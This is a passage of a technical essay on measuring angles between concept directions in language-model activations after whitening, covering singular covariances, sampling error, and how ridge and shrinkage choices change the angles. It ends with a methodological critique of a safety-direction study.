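|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 11° | 45° |
| Largest angle | 45° | 90° |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.73 | 0.25 |

With whitened angles, the mean squared cosine is the average fraction of variance explained when we express the smaller subspace's readout scores as k uncorrelated scores with variance 1 and predict each one by linear regression from the larger subspace's scores. Here, that fraction is 25%.

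Each score leaves out some information about how the subspaces relate. A single shared direction brings the smallest angle to 0°, even if the other eight directions of two nine-dimensional subspaces are unrelated. Adding a direction to a subspace can lower the smallest angle but never raise it, so larger subspaces tend to look closer, and their angles need to be compared with those between random subspaces of the same size. Conversely, one unshared direction is enough to bring the largest angle to 90°. The mean squared cosine is 0.5 both for two planes that share one direction and are perpendicular in the other, and for two planes with both angles at 45°. It also equals 1 whenever the larger subspace contains the smaller one, however many extra dimensions the larger one has. For subspaces of a few dimensions, listing all the angles takes no more space than explaining a score.

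## What happens when dimensions outnumber samples

Every formula for a whitened angle uses the inverse of Σ. Researchers estimate Σ from a sample of activations, and the estimate has an inverse only if there are more activations than dimensions. Software can return an angle even when the estimate has no inverse. But if the same activations also define the concepts, that angle depends only on how the researcher sorted the texts into groups, so random numbers in place of the activations would give the same value. With slightly more samples than dimensions, the angle depends on the model, but its sampling error is large.

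### Why the inverse does not exist

Let S be the covariance of a sample of n activations x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄. Every column of S is a weighted sum of the n deviations xᵢ − x̄. The deviations sum to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others, and they span at most n − 1 dimensions. S therefore has rank at most n − 1. Zeng and colleagues built their happy–sad direction from 200 prompts. With d = 4,096, a covariance from 200 activations has rank at most 199, so the sample variance is exactly zero in at least 3,897 mutually perpendicular directions. S then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by these zeros.

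A program may still return an inverse of the singular covariance matrix, because rounding turns its zero eigenvalues into tiny nonzero numbers. Their reciprocals are enormous, so rounding error determines the angle.

The sample covariance S can be invertible only if there are at least d + 1 samples. For independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with an invertible covariance, d + 1 samples are also enough. *Full-Model Optimality for Tunable Linear Generative Priors in Compressed Sensing* (2026) gives the textbook version of this result for data with a known mean, where d samples are enough because the extra sample is required only when the mean is estimated.

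### What a pseudoinverse does instead

The usual workaround is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, S⁺. It keeps the eigenvectors of S, replaces each nonzero eigenvalue with its reciprocal, and leaves zero eigenvalues unchanged. *Rethinking LDA* (2015), a paper on topic models, builds its whitening matrix this way.

The inner product uᵀS⁺v ignores any part of u and v that lies outside the span of the deviations. Within the span, whitening gives more weight to directions with less variance, so a direction with a sample variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10,000, but a direction with a sample variance of zero gets no weight. With 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector has on average only 5% of its squared length inside the span, so S⁺ would compare two such vectors using only that small part of each.

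Concept directions that come from the same 200 activations lie entirely inside the span and lose nothing. Their angle has a different problem.

### When the angle depends only on the labels

Let X be the d × n matrix whose columns are the deviations xᵢ − x̄, so that S = XXᵀ/(n − 1). A difference of class means is a weighted sum of activations. Each of the n₁ examples with the concept has weight 1/n₁, each of the n₀ examples without it has weight −1/n₀, and any other example has weight 0. Call this list of n weights the label contrast a. The weights add up to zero, so x̄ cancels and the concept direction is δ_a = Xa. For a second concept with label contrast b, the direction is δ_b = Xb. Their whitened inner product is

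δ_aᵀS⁺δ_b = (n − 1) · aᵀ [Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X] b

The matrix in square brackets is the orthogonal projection onto the row space of X. Every row of X adds up to zero. Suppose that n ≤ d and that the examples are in general position, meaning that no example is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. Then the rows span the whole space of lists that add up to zero. Both a and b belong to that space, so the projection leaves them unchanged:

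δ_aᵀS⁺δ_b = (n − 1) · aᵀb

cos θ = aᵀb / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

No activation appears on the right-hand side. The result also holds at n = d + 1, where S⁺ is the ordinary inverse, so three texts with two-dimensional activations can illustrate it: a neutral text at (0, 0), a text with the first concept at (10, 0) and a text with the second concept at (9, 1). The concept directions are (10, 0) and (9, 1), which are 6° apart under the Euclidean inner product and 60° apart after whitening. If the last text is instead at (−3, 7), the Euclidean angle becomes 113°, but the whitened angle is still 60°.

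Whitening with S turns any triangle into an equilateral one. In the same way, it moves n examples in general position to the corners of a regular simplex, where every pair is equally far apart. The distances between whitened examples therefore no longer depend on how similar or different the texts were in the model.

The experimental design then determines the angle between two concepts. If the concepts use disjoint sets of examples, a and b are never nonzero in the same position, so aᵀb = 0 and the angle is exactly 90°. Any two concepts with disjoint examples would give this angle, so it is not evidence that the model represents them independently.

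Suppose instead that both concepts share one neutral set, and that all three groups contain m examples. Only the neutral examples contribute to aᵀb, which is m · (1/m)² = 1/m. The squared length of each contrast is 2/m, so the cosine is 1/2 and the angle is 60°. The angle changes when the group sizes differ, but the model still has no influence on it. With 100 examples of each concept, the angle is about 25° for a neutral set of 10 and about 85° for a neutral set of 1,000.

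When both labels apply to the same examples, the cosine equals the correlation between the two labels. For the earlier mix of French, English, formal and informal texts, the cosine is 0.6 in every model.

Adding unrelated texts to the covariance sample still leaves the angle independent of the activations if the total sample size is at most d + 1. The same derivation applies, with the extra texts given weight 0 in both contrasts. For example, with 4,096 dimensions, 200 concept prompts and 3,000 additional texts give the same angle as the prompts alone. A ridge, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue, makes the angle depend on the activations again, but also on the constant.

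### Perfect readouts

The best readout for the first concept is now S⁺δ_a, and by the same algebra it gives example i a score of (n − 1)·aᵢ, measured from the mean. Each concept's scores are therefore its label contrast, rescaled. The whitened cosine is the correlation between the two concepts' scores, so it reflects only how the two sets of labels are related.

Statisticians call this effect complete data piling because all examples of a class pile up at a single score. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes the direction that separates the two piles as widely as possible. The formula for this direction, which Ahn and Marron derived in 2010, uses the pseudoinverse of the total covariance. With d ≥ n − 1 and examples in general position, such a readout exists for every labelling of the examples, even a random one, so its perfect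 accuracy on these examples is not evidence that the model represents the concept.

Mass-mean probing uses the within-class covariance, but this does not fix the angle. When d ≥ n − 1, some directions separate the classes and have zero variance within each class. These directions separate the classes best in the sample, yet the pseudoinverse of the within-class covariance gives them zero weight. The resulting angle depends on the activations, but it omits the part of each displacement that best distinguishes the classes.

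Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, proved the corresponding result for uncentred data. When n ≤ d, whitening turns the n × n matrix of inner products between examples into the identity matrix. A network with a fully connected first layer, whose initial weights favour no direction, can learn from its inputs only through that matrix. Whitening the training and test inputs together when n ≤ d therefore leaves the network's test predictions with no information about the correct labels.

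The sample size is the number of vectors used to compute the covariance, even if each vector is an average over many texts. Suppose a researcher has mean activations for ten languages, each from a million tokens, and whitens them with the covariance of those ten means. If the means are in general position, that covariance has rank 9, and French minus English and German minus English will be 60° apart at every layer of every model. *Nonparametric Estimation of Multi-View Latent Variable Models* (Song, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2018) deliberately uses an uncentred version of this effect. Its algorithm for recovering hidden categories from data whitens a matrix made of k category means so that the means, weighted by how common each category is, become exactly orthogonal. The same algebra applies to the rows of an unembedding matrix in a model with at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens.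 *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses this to help explain why nonsense concepts can look as orderly as real ones.

### Slightly more samples than dimensions

Once n exceeds d + 1, the whitened examples can no longer all be equally far apart, and the activations begin to influence the angles. Wadia and colleagues counted how many numbers are enough to determine everything their kind of network can learn from a dataset's inputs. When n > d, the count is at most nd − d(d − 1)/2 before whitening and (n − d)d after it. For 4,200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, whitening reduces this maximum from 8.8 million to 0.43 million, leaving about 5%. For 41,000 examples in the same number of dimensions, about 95% remains.

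The eigenvalues of S are still poor estimates in this range. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. For large n and d with ratio q = d/n below 1, the Marchenko–Pastur law places the sample eigenvalues between

(1 − √q)² and (1 + √q)²

*Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) plots the eigenvalue distribution for q = 0.5, when there are twice as many samples as dimensions. The eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.9, so inverting S gives some directions 34 times the weight of others, although all have the same true variance.

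Only the ratio of samples to dimensions matters, so 8,192 samples in 4,096 dimensions give the same spread of eigenvalues as 200 samples in 100 dimensions. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) emphasises that a large number of samples does not by itself prevent this spread. Bringing every eigenvalue within 10% of its true value would take about 420 samples per dimension, or 1.7 million activations in 4,096 dimensions.

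### The standard error of a whitened cosine

The error in an angle is much smaller than this spread suggests if the two directions were chosen without using the covariance sample. Such a direction has components along many sample eigenvectors, so weights that are too large partly cancel weights that are too small. When the activations are independent and Gaussian, (n − 1)S has a Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Estimating the mean uses up the other degree of freedom. This distribution gives the exact size of the remaining error.

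Let u and v be the two directions and ρ their true whitened cosine. The derivation has four steps.

1. Transform the activations and both directions by Σ^(-1/2). The estimated cosine stays the same, because whitened angles do not change under invertible linear maps. The true covariance is now the identity, so the anisotropy of the original activations has no effect on the error.
2. Rotate the coordinates so that u and v lie in the plane of the first two. Their inner products now involve only the upper-left 2 × 2 block of S⁻¹.
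3. The inverse of that block is the covariance that remains in the first two coordinates after a linear regression on the other d − 2. By a lemma in *Equivariant minimax dominators of the MLE in the array normal model* (2014), this remainder, multiplied by n − 1, also has a Wishart distribution, and each coordinate in the regression removes one degree of freedom. The number left is (n − 1) − (d − 2) = n − d + 1.
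4. Inverting a 2 × 2 covariance matrix reverses the sign of its correlation and leaves the size unchanged. The estimated whitened cosine therefore has exactly the distribution of an ordinary sample correlation with true value ρ and n − d + 1 degrees of freedom.

The usual large-sample formula for a correlation then gives a standard error of about

(1 − ρ²) / √(n − d)

The precision of the estimate depends on how far the number of activations, n, exceeds the number of dimensions, d. With 4,200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, accounting for the other coordinates uses up about 4,096 observations, so the estimate is about as precise as a correlation computed from a hundred observations.

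The same distribution also describes whitened lengths. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) proves that a diagonal entry of an inverted Wishart matrix with identity scale is the reciprocal of a chi-squared variable. For S⁻¹, this means the estimated squared length δᵀS⁻¹δ is on average (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) times the true value, and the average is infinite when n ≤ d + 2. The table gives both kinds of error for d = 4,096.

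| Samples n | n − d | Standard error at ρ = 0 | Standard error at ρ = 0.6 | 95% range for a true angle of 90° | Squared length, estimated ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 104 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 79° to 101° | 41 |
| 5,000 | 904 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 86° to 94° | 5.5 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 88° to 92° | 2.0 |
| 41,000 | 36,904 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 89.4° to 90.6° | 1.1 |

A whitened cosine of −0.20 would be only two standard errors from zero with 4,200 samples. With 8,192 samples, it would be almost 13 standard errors from zero, even though the sample eigenvalues still differ by up to a factor of 34.

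Lengths converge more slowly than angles. At n = 4,200, the estimated whitened length of a displacement would be about 6.4 times the true length, and the apparent separation between two classes would be inflated by the same factor. This factor cancels in the cosine because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

The extreme case is n = d + 1, the smallest sample with an invertible covariance. For two directions that are truly at 90°, the estimated angle is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0° and 180°. If the directions were estimated from the same d + 1 examples as the covariance, the angle would be fixed by the labels. At this sample size, a stable angle across layers or models is therefore not evidence that the estimate is precise.

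### Error in the directions themselves

The standard error treats u and v as known, but researchers estimate them from examples as well. Suppose Σ is known exactly and describes the variation within each group of texts. The whitened difference between two group means then contains sampling noise with a squared length of about

d · (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

With 4,096 dimensions and 100 independent texts per group, the noise in the whitened difference between group means has an expected squared length of about 82, so it is about nine standard deviations long. If a concept's true separation were five standard deviations, the measured difference would be mostly noise.

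This noise reproduces the effect of the label contrasts. If two concepts share a neutral set of 100 texts, they share the error in its mean, which adds about 4,096/100 = 41 to their whitened inner product. For two displacements that are truly perpendicular and five standard deviations long, the expected cosine is roughly 41/(25 + 82) = 0.38, an angle of 68°. As the noise grows relative to the true displacements, the angle approaches the 60° of the earlier case. Using separate neutral sets removes the shared term, but the noise still moves every angle towards 90°, so a true cosine of 0.8 would be estimated as about 0.19.

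More examples of each concept would reduce this error, but a larger covariance sample would not, because Σ was already exact. With 10,000 independent texts per group, the squared length of the noise falls to 0.8. Matched pairs of texts can also help, since variation shared by both texts in a pair cancels in their difference.

### Convergence on real activations

Gaussian theory predicts that twice as many samples as dimensions gives fairly precise inner products. The fact-editing method MEMIT provides a test on language models. Like its predecessor ROME, it inverts an uncentred matrix of internal vectors. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, collected the statistics for this matrix in GPT-J from 100,000 samples of Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

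*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the precomputation at about 44 million vectors per layer and tests how many the editing method needs. The vectors come from the model's feed-forward blocks and have 6,400 dimensions in GPT2-XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. Editing got worse with about as many vectors as dimensions, but with twice as many vectors as dimensions, the results for both models were nearly identical to those from 44 million. For independent Gaussian vectors, the standard error of a whitened cosine at that larger sample size would be 0.013 in GPT2-XL and 0.008 in GPT-J, so the result is in line with the theory. However, the study measured how often edits succeeded, which can stay the same while angles change.

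Llama-2-7B needed more vectors, because some of its matrices could not be inverted when the number of vectors equalled the number of dimensions. For small batches of edits, this also happened at other low multiples of the number of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the cause was high correlation between the vectors, and they added a small regularisation term to make the inversion possible. With ten times as many vectors as dimensions, Llama-2-7B also came reliably close to the full result. They recommend this multiple in general, and it corresponds to the last row of the table.

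Rare features of text make convergence slower than the Gaussian formula predicts. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For one pair of adjacent layers, at least 96% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer of 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the share was still 86%. Even in samples this large, the correlation between two such features depends on a handful of tokens. A concept that appears in one of every 10,000 tokens would occur only about four times in 41,000 tokens, too few to estimate its variance.

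### Why tokens from one document count for less

The formula also assumes independent samples, but tokens from the same document are not independent. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured this dependence in five models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They took 500 texts, subtracted the average activation at each token position, and compared the activation at the last token with those at earlier tokens. In the shallowest layers, the similarity disappeared within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it levelled off and remained above zero across the whole text.

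This plateau comes from a component that all tokens of a text share. It vanished when Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's mean activation in Gemma 2, but remained when they shuffled the tokens within each text. The shared component may reflect the text's topic or language. A thousand tokens from one text therefore provide only one observation of this component.

The loss can be large. Suppose that, along some direction, any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of c, and that each document contributes m tokens. For Gaussian data, the estimated variance along that direction is as precise as one from

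n / (1 + (m − 1)c²)

independent samples. With 41 documents of 1,000 tokens each and c = 0.5, the 41,000 tokens are worth about 160. With c = 0.1 they are worth about 3,700, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. The value of c differs between directions, and an average over all of them, such as the one Cagnetta and Acevedo report, can hide directions with a much higher correlation.

Random-matrix theory offers corrections for dependent samples. *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples* shows how to compute the sample eigenvalues when the correlations between samples are known, and *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* includes such correlations in its estimator. Both assume that every coordinate has the same pattern of correlation across samples. In activations, a direction that encodes topic may hardly change over a document while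 one that encodes the current word changes at every token, so these corrections are only approximate.

Drawing fewer tokens from more documents is a more direct solution. *ICA Lens* (2026) used one million activations per model from random token positions in Pile-10k, an average of about 100 from each of its 10,000 documents. At c = 0.5, these would be equivalent to about 39,000 independent samples. A researcher can estimate the remaining error by splitting the documents into two halves and computing every angle from each half. Splitting the tokens at random would put parts of the same documents in both halves, so the two estimates would agree too closely.

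## Ridge, shrinkage and truncation as choices of metric

Inverting a sample covariance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which have the largest relative errors. The usual remedies change the eigenvalues before the inversion and keep the eigenvectors. Each remedy defines a different inner product, so two studies reporting a "whitened angle" may have used different metrics. Their results can differ by more than 100° for the same vectors and data.

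### One weight for each eigenvector

Let S be the sample covariance, with eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d and eigenvalues s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_d. All the remedies replace S⁻¹ with a matrix that has the same eigenvectors, so the inner product of u and v becomes

g(s₁)·(uᵀe₁)(vᵀe₁) + … + g(s_d)·(uᵀe_d)(vᵀe_d)

Here g(s) is the weight an inner product gives to a direction with sample variance s. The Euclidean inner product has g(s) = 1, and exact whitening has g(s) = 1/s. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant doesn't change the cosine, so only their ratios matter.

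| Remedy | Weight g(s) | Weight at s = 0 | Becomes Euclidean at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1/(s + λ) | 1/λ | λ → ∞ |
| Linear shrinkage | 1/((1 − ρ)s + ρs̄) | 1/(ρs̄) | ρ = 1 |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | 1/f(s) | 1/f(0) | f constant |
| Eigenvalue clipping | 1/max(s, c) | 1/c | c ≥ s₁ |
| Partial whitening | 1/s^α | undefined | α = 0 |
| Top k components | 1/s for s₁, …, s_k, otherwise 0 | 0 | never |

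In the table, s̄ is the average eigenvalue and f is a function from random-matrix theory. The researcher or a formula sets λ, ρ, c, α and k. Full shrinkage (ρ = 1) weights every direction equally, so it gives the Euclidean angle. A smaller ρ gives a metric between the whitened and Euclidean ones, as do ridge, clipping and partial whitening. Keeping only the top k components does not lead to the Euclidean angle. At k = 1, the angle between any two vectors with a nonzero component along e₁ is 0° or 180°.

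A regularised angle loses the main theoretical advantage of whitening, its invariance under changes of coordinates. Adding λI to S adds the same variance along every axis, and the effect depends on the units of each axis. Rotations still leave the angle unchanged. Ridge and clipping also depend on the overall scale of the activations. If all activations grow tenfold, every eigenvalue grows a hundredfold, so the same λ is a hundredth as large relative to the eigenvalues.

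### How a ridge can reverse an angle

With a ridge λ, directions with a variance s far above λ get almost exactly the weight 1/s, as in ordinary whitening. Directions with a variance far below λ get a weight close to 1/λ, so the metric is nearly Euclidean among them. Clipping does the same but with a sharp boundary at c, and when c = λ, the ridge and clipping weights never differ by more than a factor of 2.

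Adding the ridge λI to S changes the covariance in the same way as adding independent noise with variance λ to every coordinate of the activations. The cosine under (S + λI)⁻¹ is therefore the correlation between the best linear readouts of the two concepts from these noisy activations. At λ = 0.001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03 per coordinate.

An example with three coordinates shows how strongly the choice of λ can matter. Let S = diag(100, 1, 0), and take u = (10, 1, 0.01) and v = (10, 1, −0.01). The vectors agree in the first two coordinates and differ only in the third, which holds about a millionth of their squared length and in which the sample has no variance. The cosine is

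(a − b)/(a + b), with a = 100/(100 + λ) + 1/(1 + λ) and b = 0.0001/λ

| λ | a (inside the span) | b (outside the span) | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1° |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 25° |
| 0.00005 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.00 | 90° |
| 0.000001 | 2.00 | 100 | −0.96 | 164° |

The pseudoinverse drops the third coordinate and gives 0°, while a very small ridge gives nearly the opposite answer, so the two methods are not interchangeable here.

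To find the limit in general, split each vector into a part inside the span of the centred data and a part outside it, u = u_in + u_out and v = v_in + v_out. S has no variance outside the span, so the ridge alone sets the weight there:

uᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹v = u_inᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹v_in + u_outᵀv_out/λ

Multiplying by λ does not change the cosine. As λ goes to 0, λ times the first term vanishes and the second becomes u_outᵀv_out. If both vectors have a part outside the span, the cosine therefore tends to

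u_outᵀv_out / (‖u_out‖ · ‖v_out‖)

As λ tends to 0, the ridge cosine of two vectors that both reach outside the span of the reference data tends to the Euclidean cosine of their outside parts, about which the data contain no information. If only one vector reaches outside the span, the angle tends to 90°, because that vector's length under the ridge metric grows without limit while the inner product stays finite. The ridge angle tends to the pseudoinverse angle only when both vectors lie inside the span. The outside part of u contributes more to its squared length than the inside part only when λ is smaller than roughly ‖u_out‖²/(u_inᵀS⁺u_in), which is 0.00005 in the example.

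### Linear shrinkage and the Ledoit–Wolf estimate

Linear shrinkage replaces S with (1 − ρ)S + ρs̄I. Dividing by 1 − ρ gives S + λI with

λ = ρs̄/(1 − ρ)

so linear shrinkage and ridge produce exactly the same set of angles. The difference is that ρ is a proportion, which makes the result independent of the overall scale. In the example, ρ = 0.05 corresponds to λ = 1.8, far above the values at which the angle reverses.

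Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, used this fixed value of 0.05. They tracked eight directions for modes of reasoning, such as planning and verifying, while a model worked on a problem, and whitened the eight scores so that correlated directions would not count twice. They also clipped the eigenvalues from below. The eight eigenvalues sum to 8s̄, so none can exceed that, and shrinkage alone limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights to 153. For full activations with 4,096 dimensions, the same ρ would allow a ratio of about 78,000, so 5% shrinkage restrains the weights much less there.

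Ledoit and Wolf proposed a formula in 2004 that computes ρ from the data. It rests on a trade-off between two errors. Let b² be the expected squared distance between S and the true covariance Σ, and a² the squared distance between Σ and s̄I, both summed over all matrix entries. If s̄ equals the true average variance, the expected squared error of the shrunken matrix is

(1 − ρ)²b² + ρ²a²

which is smallest at ρ = b²/(a² + b²). The denominator is the expected squared distance between S and s̄I, which one can compute from the sample. The numerator needs an estimate of how much S would vary between samples, and the scatter of the individual activations provides one. The full procedure is:

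1. Centre the activations, zᵢ = xᵢ − x̄, and compute S as the average of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ.
2. Compute the average eigenvalue, s̄ = tr S/d.
3. Compute V, the sum of the squared entries of S − s̄I. It equals the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)² over all eigenvalues.
4. For each activation, sum the squared entries of zᵢzᵢᵀ − S. Average these n sums and divide by n to get E, the estimated sampling error of S. A shorter route to the same number is E = (average of ‖zᵢ‖⁴ − tr S²)/n.
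5. Set ρ = E/V, or 1 if that is smaller.
6. Return (1 − ρ)S + ρs̄I.

Step 1 divides by n rather than n − 1, which changes only the overall scale. For the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), S is diag(4.5, 0.5) and s̄ is 2.5, so V = 2² + 2² = 8. The fourth powers of the lengths average 41 and tr S² is 20.5, so E = 20.5/4 ≈ 5.1 and ρ ≈ 0.64. The shrunk covariance is about diag(3.2, 1.8), which reduces the ratio of the first axis's variance to the second's from 9 to about 1.8.

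Oracle approximating shrinkage, which Chen, Wiesel, Eldar and Hero introduced in 2010, has the same form but assumes Gaussian data. That assumption lets it compute ρ from two traces, without the individual activations:

ρ = [(1 − 2/d)·tr S² + (tr S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)·(tr S² − (tr S)²/d)]

again with 1 as the maximum. It gives ρ ≈ 0.78 for the four points.

Both formulas assume independent samples, so ρ comes out too small when many tokens come from the same document.

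### Why automatic shrinkage can misjudge an angle

Both formulas minimise the error in Σ, but the angle depends on Σ⁻¹, where an error of a given size has a much larger effect if the eigenvalue is small. Suppose an estimate puts an eigenvalue of 100 at 101 and an eigenvalue of 0.01 at 0.02. The first error adds 1 to the squared error in Σ and changes the corresponding weight in Σ⁻¹ by about 1%. The second adds only 0.0001 to the squared error but halves the corresponding weight.

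The effect on ρ is easiest to see through the participation ratio r = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which measures how many directions share the variance. It is d when all eigenvalues are equal and close to 1 when one dominates. For Gaussian data with r much smaller than d, the best ρ for estimating Σ is roughly

(1 + r)/(n + 1 + r)

The number of dimensions no longer appears in the formula. In Qwen3-8B, where two components held 98% of the variance, r is at most about 2, so 600 samples would give a ρ of about 0.5%. S stays almost unchanged because 600 samples estimate the dominant components well, but those samples have no variance in about 3,500 of the 4,096 dimensions.

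Errors in the eigenvectors make the mismatch worse. Suppose a sample eigenvector lies halfway between a true eigenvector with variance 100 and one with variance 1. The true variance along it is 50.5, so inverting an ideal estimate of Σ gives it a weight of about 0.02. An ideal estimate of Σ⁻¹ gives it a weight of (0.01 + 1)/2, or about 0.5, about 25 times as much.

The other weakness is in the target s̄I, because one huge eigenvalue can raise the average far above nearly all the others. If one eigenvalue is 10,000 and the other 999 are 1, the average is about 11, and shrinkage with ρ = 0.05 lifts the small ones from 1 to 1.5. This matters when the small eigenvalues differ. If half of them are 1.9 and half are 0.1, a ratio of 19, the same shrinkage reduces the ratio to 3.7, which removes most of the differences that whitening should take into account. Without the large eigenvalue, the ratio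 would fall only to 13.

When Ledoit and Wolf's formula sets ρ, the same eigenvalue can cause the opposite error. With 600 Gaussian samples from the distribution with one eigenvalue of 10,000 and 999 of 1, ρ falls to about 0.004. Directions outside the span of the sample then get a variance of 0.04 when their true variance is 1, so their weight is 25 times too large. If the dominant eigenvalue grows further, ρ levels off near 2/(n + 2) while s̄ keeps rising. At an eigenvalue of 10 million, shrinkage adds about 33 to every small eigenvalue, which makes eigenvalues of 0.1 and 1.9 almost equal. The largest eigenvalue thus determines how strongly the method regularises all the others, although it gives no information about them. One way to avoid this is to set the few dominant components aside and shrink the remaining eigenvalues towards their own average.

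Nonlinear shrinkage avoids a common target. Among all matrices with the sample eigenvectors, the one closest to Σ assigns each eᵢ its true variance eᵢᵀΣeᵢ. Ledoit and Péché showed in 2011 that for large n and d these values follow from the sample eigenvalues alone. With q = d/n below 1, each eigenvalue s becomes

f(s) = s / ([1 − q − πq·s·H(s)]² + [πq·s·p(s)]²)

where p(s) is the density of sample eigenvalues at s, and H(s) is its Hilbert transform, a weighted balance of the eigenvalues above and below s. An isolated eigenvalue far away has almost no effect on H(s) or p(s), so it leaves the others alone. If the true covariance is the identity, f(s) equals 1 everywhere, which undoes the whole Marchenko–Pastur spread of the eigenvalues. The standard version still minimises the error in Σ, however, and a version for the inverse would aim at eᵢᵀΣ⁻¹eᵢ instead.

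Since a whitened cosine is a correlation between readouts, one can also choose λ by how well the readout (S + λI)⁻¹δ separates the classes in held-out texts. This criterion is more relevant to the angle than the error in Σ. The best λ may differ between two concepts, though, and the angle between them must be computed with a single metric.

### Intermediate metrics can disagree with both ends

Partial whitening multiplies activations by Σ^(-α/2), which gives the inner product uᵀΣ^(-α)v. For the earlier vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), α = 0.5 gives an angle of 35°, compared with 11° under the Euclidean metric and 90° under full whitening. Halving the exponent from 1 to 0.5 takes the square root of every ratio between weights, so a ratio of 400,000 becomes about 630. This limits the weight on directions with small eigenvalues, but a zero eigenvalue still has no defined weight, so a sample covariance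 with zero eigenvalues also needs a floor on its eigenvalues.

In code, "clipping" usually means setting a floor c to prevent division by zero. In random-matrix theory, it often means replacing all eigenvalues below the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur range with their average, on the assumption that they differ only by noise. This second kind of clipping whitens the large components and leaves the metric Euclidean among the rest, so it can change an angle much more than a numerical floor does.

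The angle at an intermediate ridge λ need not lie between the Euclidean and whitened angles. Let Σ = diag(1000, 1, 0.001), u = (√10, 1, 0.1) and v = (−√10, 1, −0.1), so that the vectors agree only in the middle coordinate. The Euclidean cosine is −0.82 because the first coordinate is the largest. The whitened cosine is also −0.82, because whitening enlarges the third. At λ = 1, the first and third coordinates both have little weight, and the cosine is +0.92. The angle is 145° under the Euclidean and whitened metrics but 23° at λ = 1, so a study needs to plot it over a range of λ to show how much it depends on the metric.

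### A ridge of 0.001 with 600 prompts

The choice of ridge could matter a great deal in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. The paper investigates why fine-tuning on harmless reasoning data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. It covers the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers, 2,048 dimensions) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers, 3,584 dimensions).

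The study compares a safety direction with a reasoning direction at each layer. For the safety direction, the researchers paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and with a compliant reply, then averaged the differences between the two versions' last-token activations. For the reasoning direction, they subtracted the activations for a model's own wrong solutions from those for correct reference solutions, and averaged over four sets of mathematics and science problems. They estimated the covariance from the last-token activations of 600 other prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and added a ridge of 0.001.

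The whitened cosine turns from positive to negative at layer 10 in the 3B model. In the 7B model, it starts at 0.26 and is negative from layer 4 onward. The paper reports a mean absolute value of about 0.13 and describes it as modest. That figure fits the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, where the researchers later intervened. Over all layers of the 7B model, the mean absolute value is 0.22, and at layer 26 the cosine reaches −0.75, an angle of 138°.

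With 600 activations, the covariance has rank at most 599, so the sample variance is zero in at least 1,449 dimensions of the 3B model and 2,985 of the 7B model, or 71% and 83% of the space. In those dimensions, the ridge alone sets the weight, at 1/0.001 = 1,000. The two directions come from different texts than the covariance, so group labels do not determine their angle, but the directions can also lie partly outside the span of the 600 prompts' activations.

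Even a small part outside the span could dominate the result. Suppose 5% of a direction's squared length lies outside the span and the rest lies along directions with variance 1. The outside part contributes 0.05/0.001 = 50 to the squared whitened length, and the inside part contributes 0.95. If both concept directions were like this, the published cosine would be close to the Euclidean cosine of their outside parts, which is the limit derived above. The share outside the span is easy to compute, and together with cosines at several values of λ it would show whether the outside parts dominate. The paper doesn't report raw cosines or how its results change with λ.

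It does report that the condition number of the regularised covariance stays below 400,000 at every layer. This ensures that the computer solves the linear system accurately, but not that the angle is insensitive to λ. In the three-coordinate example, the condition number is 100,000 at λ = 0.001 and 100 million at λ = 0.000001. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic handles both easily, but the cosine changes from 0.90 to −0.96.

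The fixed ridge also complicates comparisons between layers. Activations grow with depth in these models, and the paper attributes very large movements in the last two layers of the 3B model to this growth. A ridge of 0.001 is therefore smaller relative to the variance in late layers than in early ones. Part of the change from positive to negative cosines might occur because the metric is closer to Euclidean in early layers and closer to full whitening in late ones. Setting the ridge to a fixed fraction of s̄ at each layer would rule this out.

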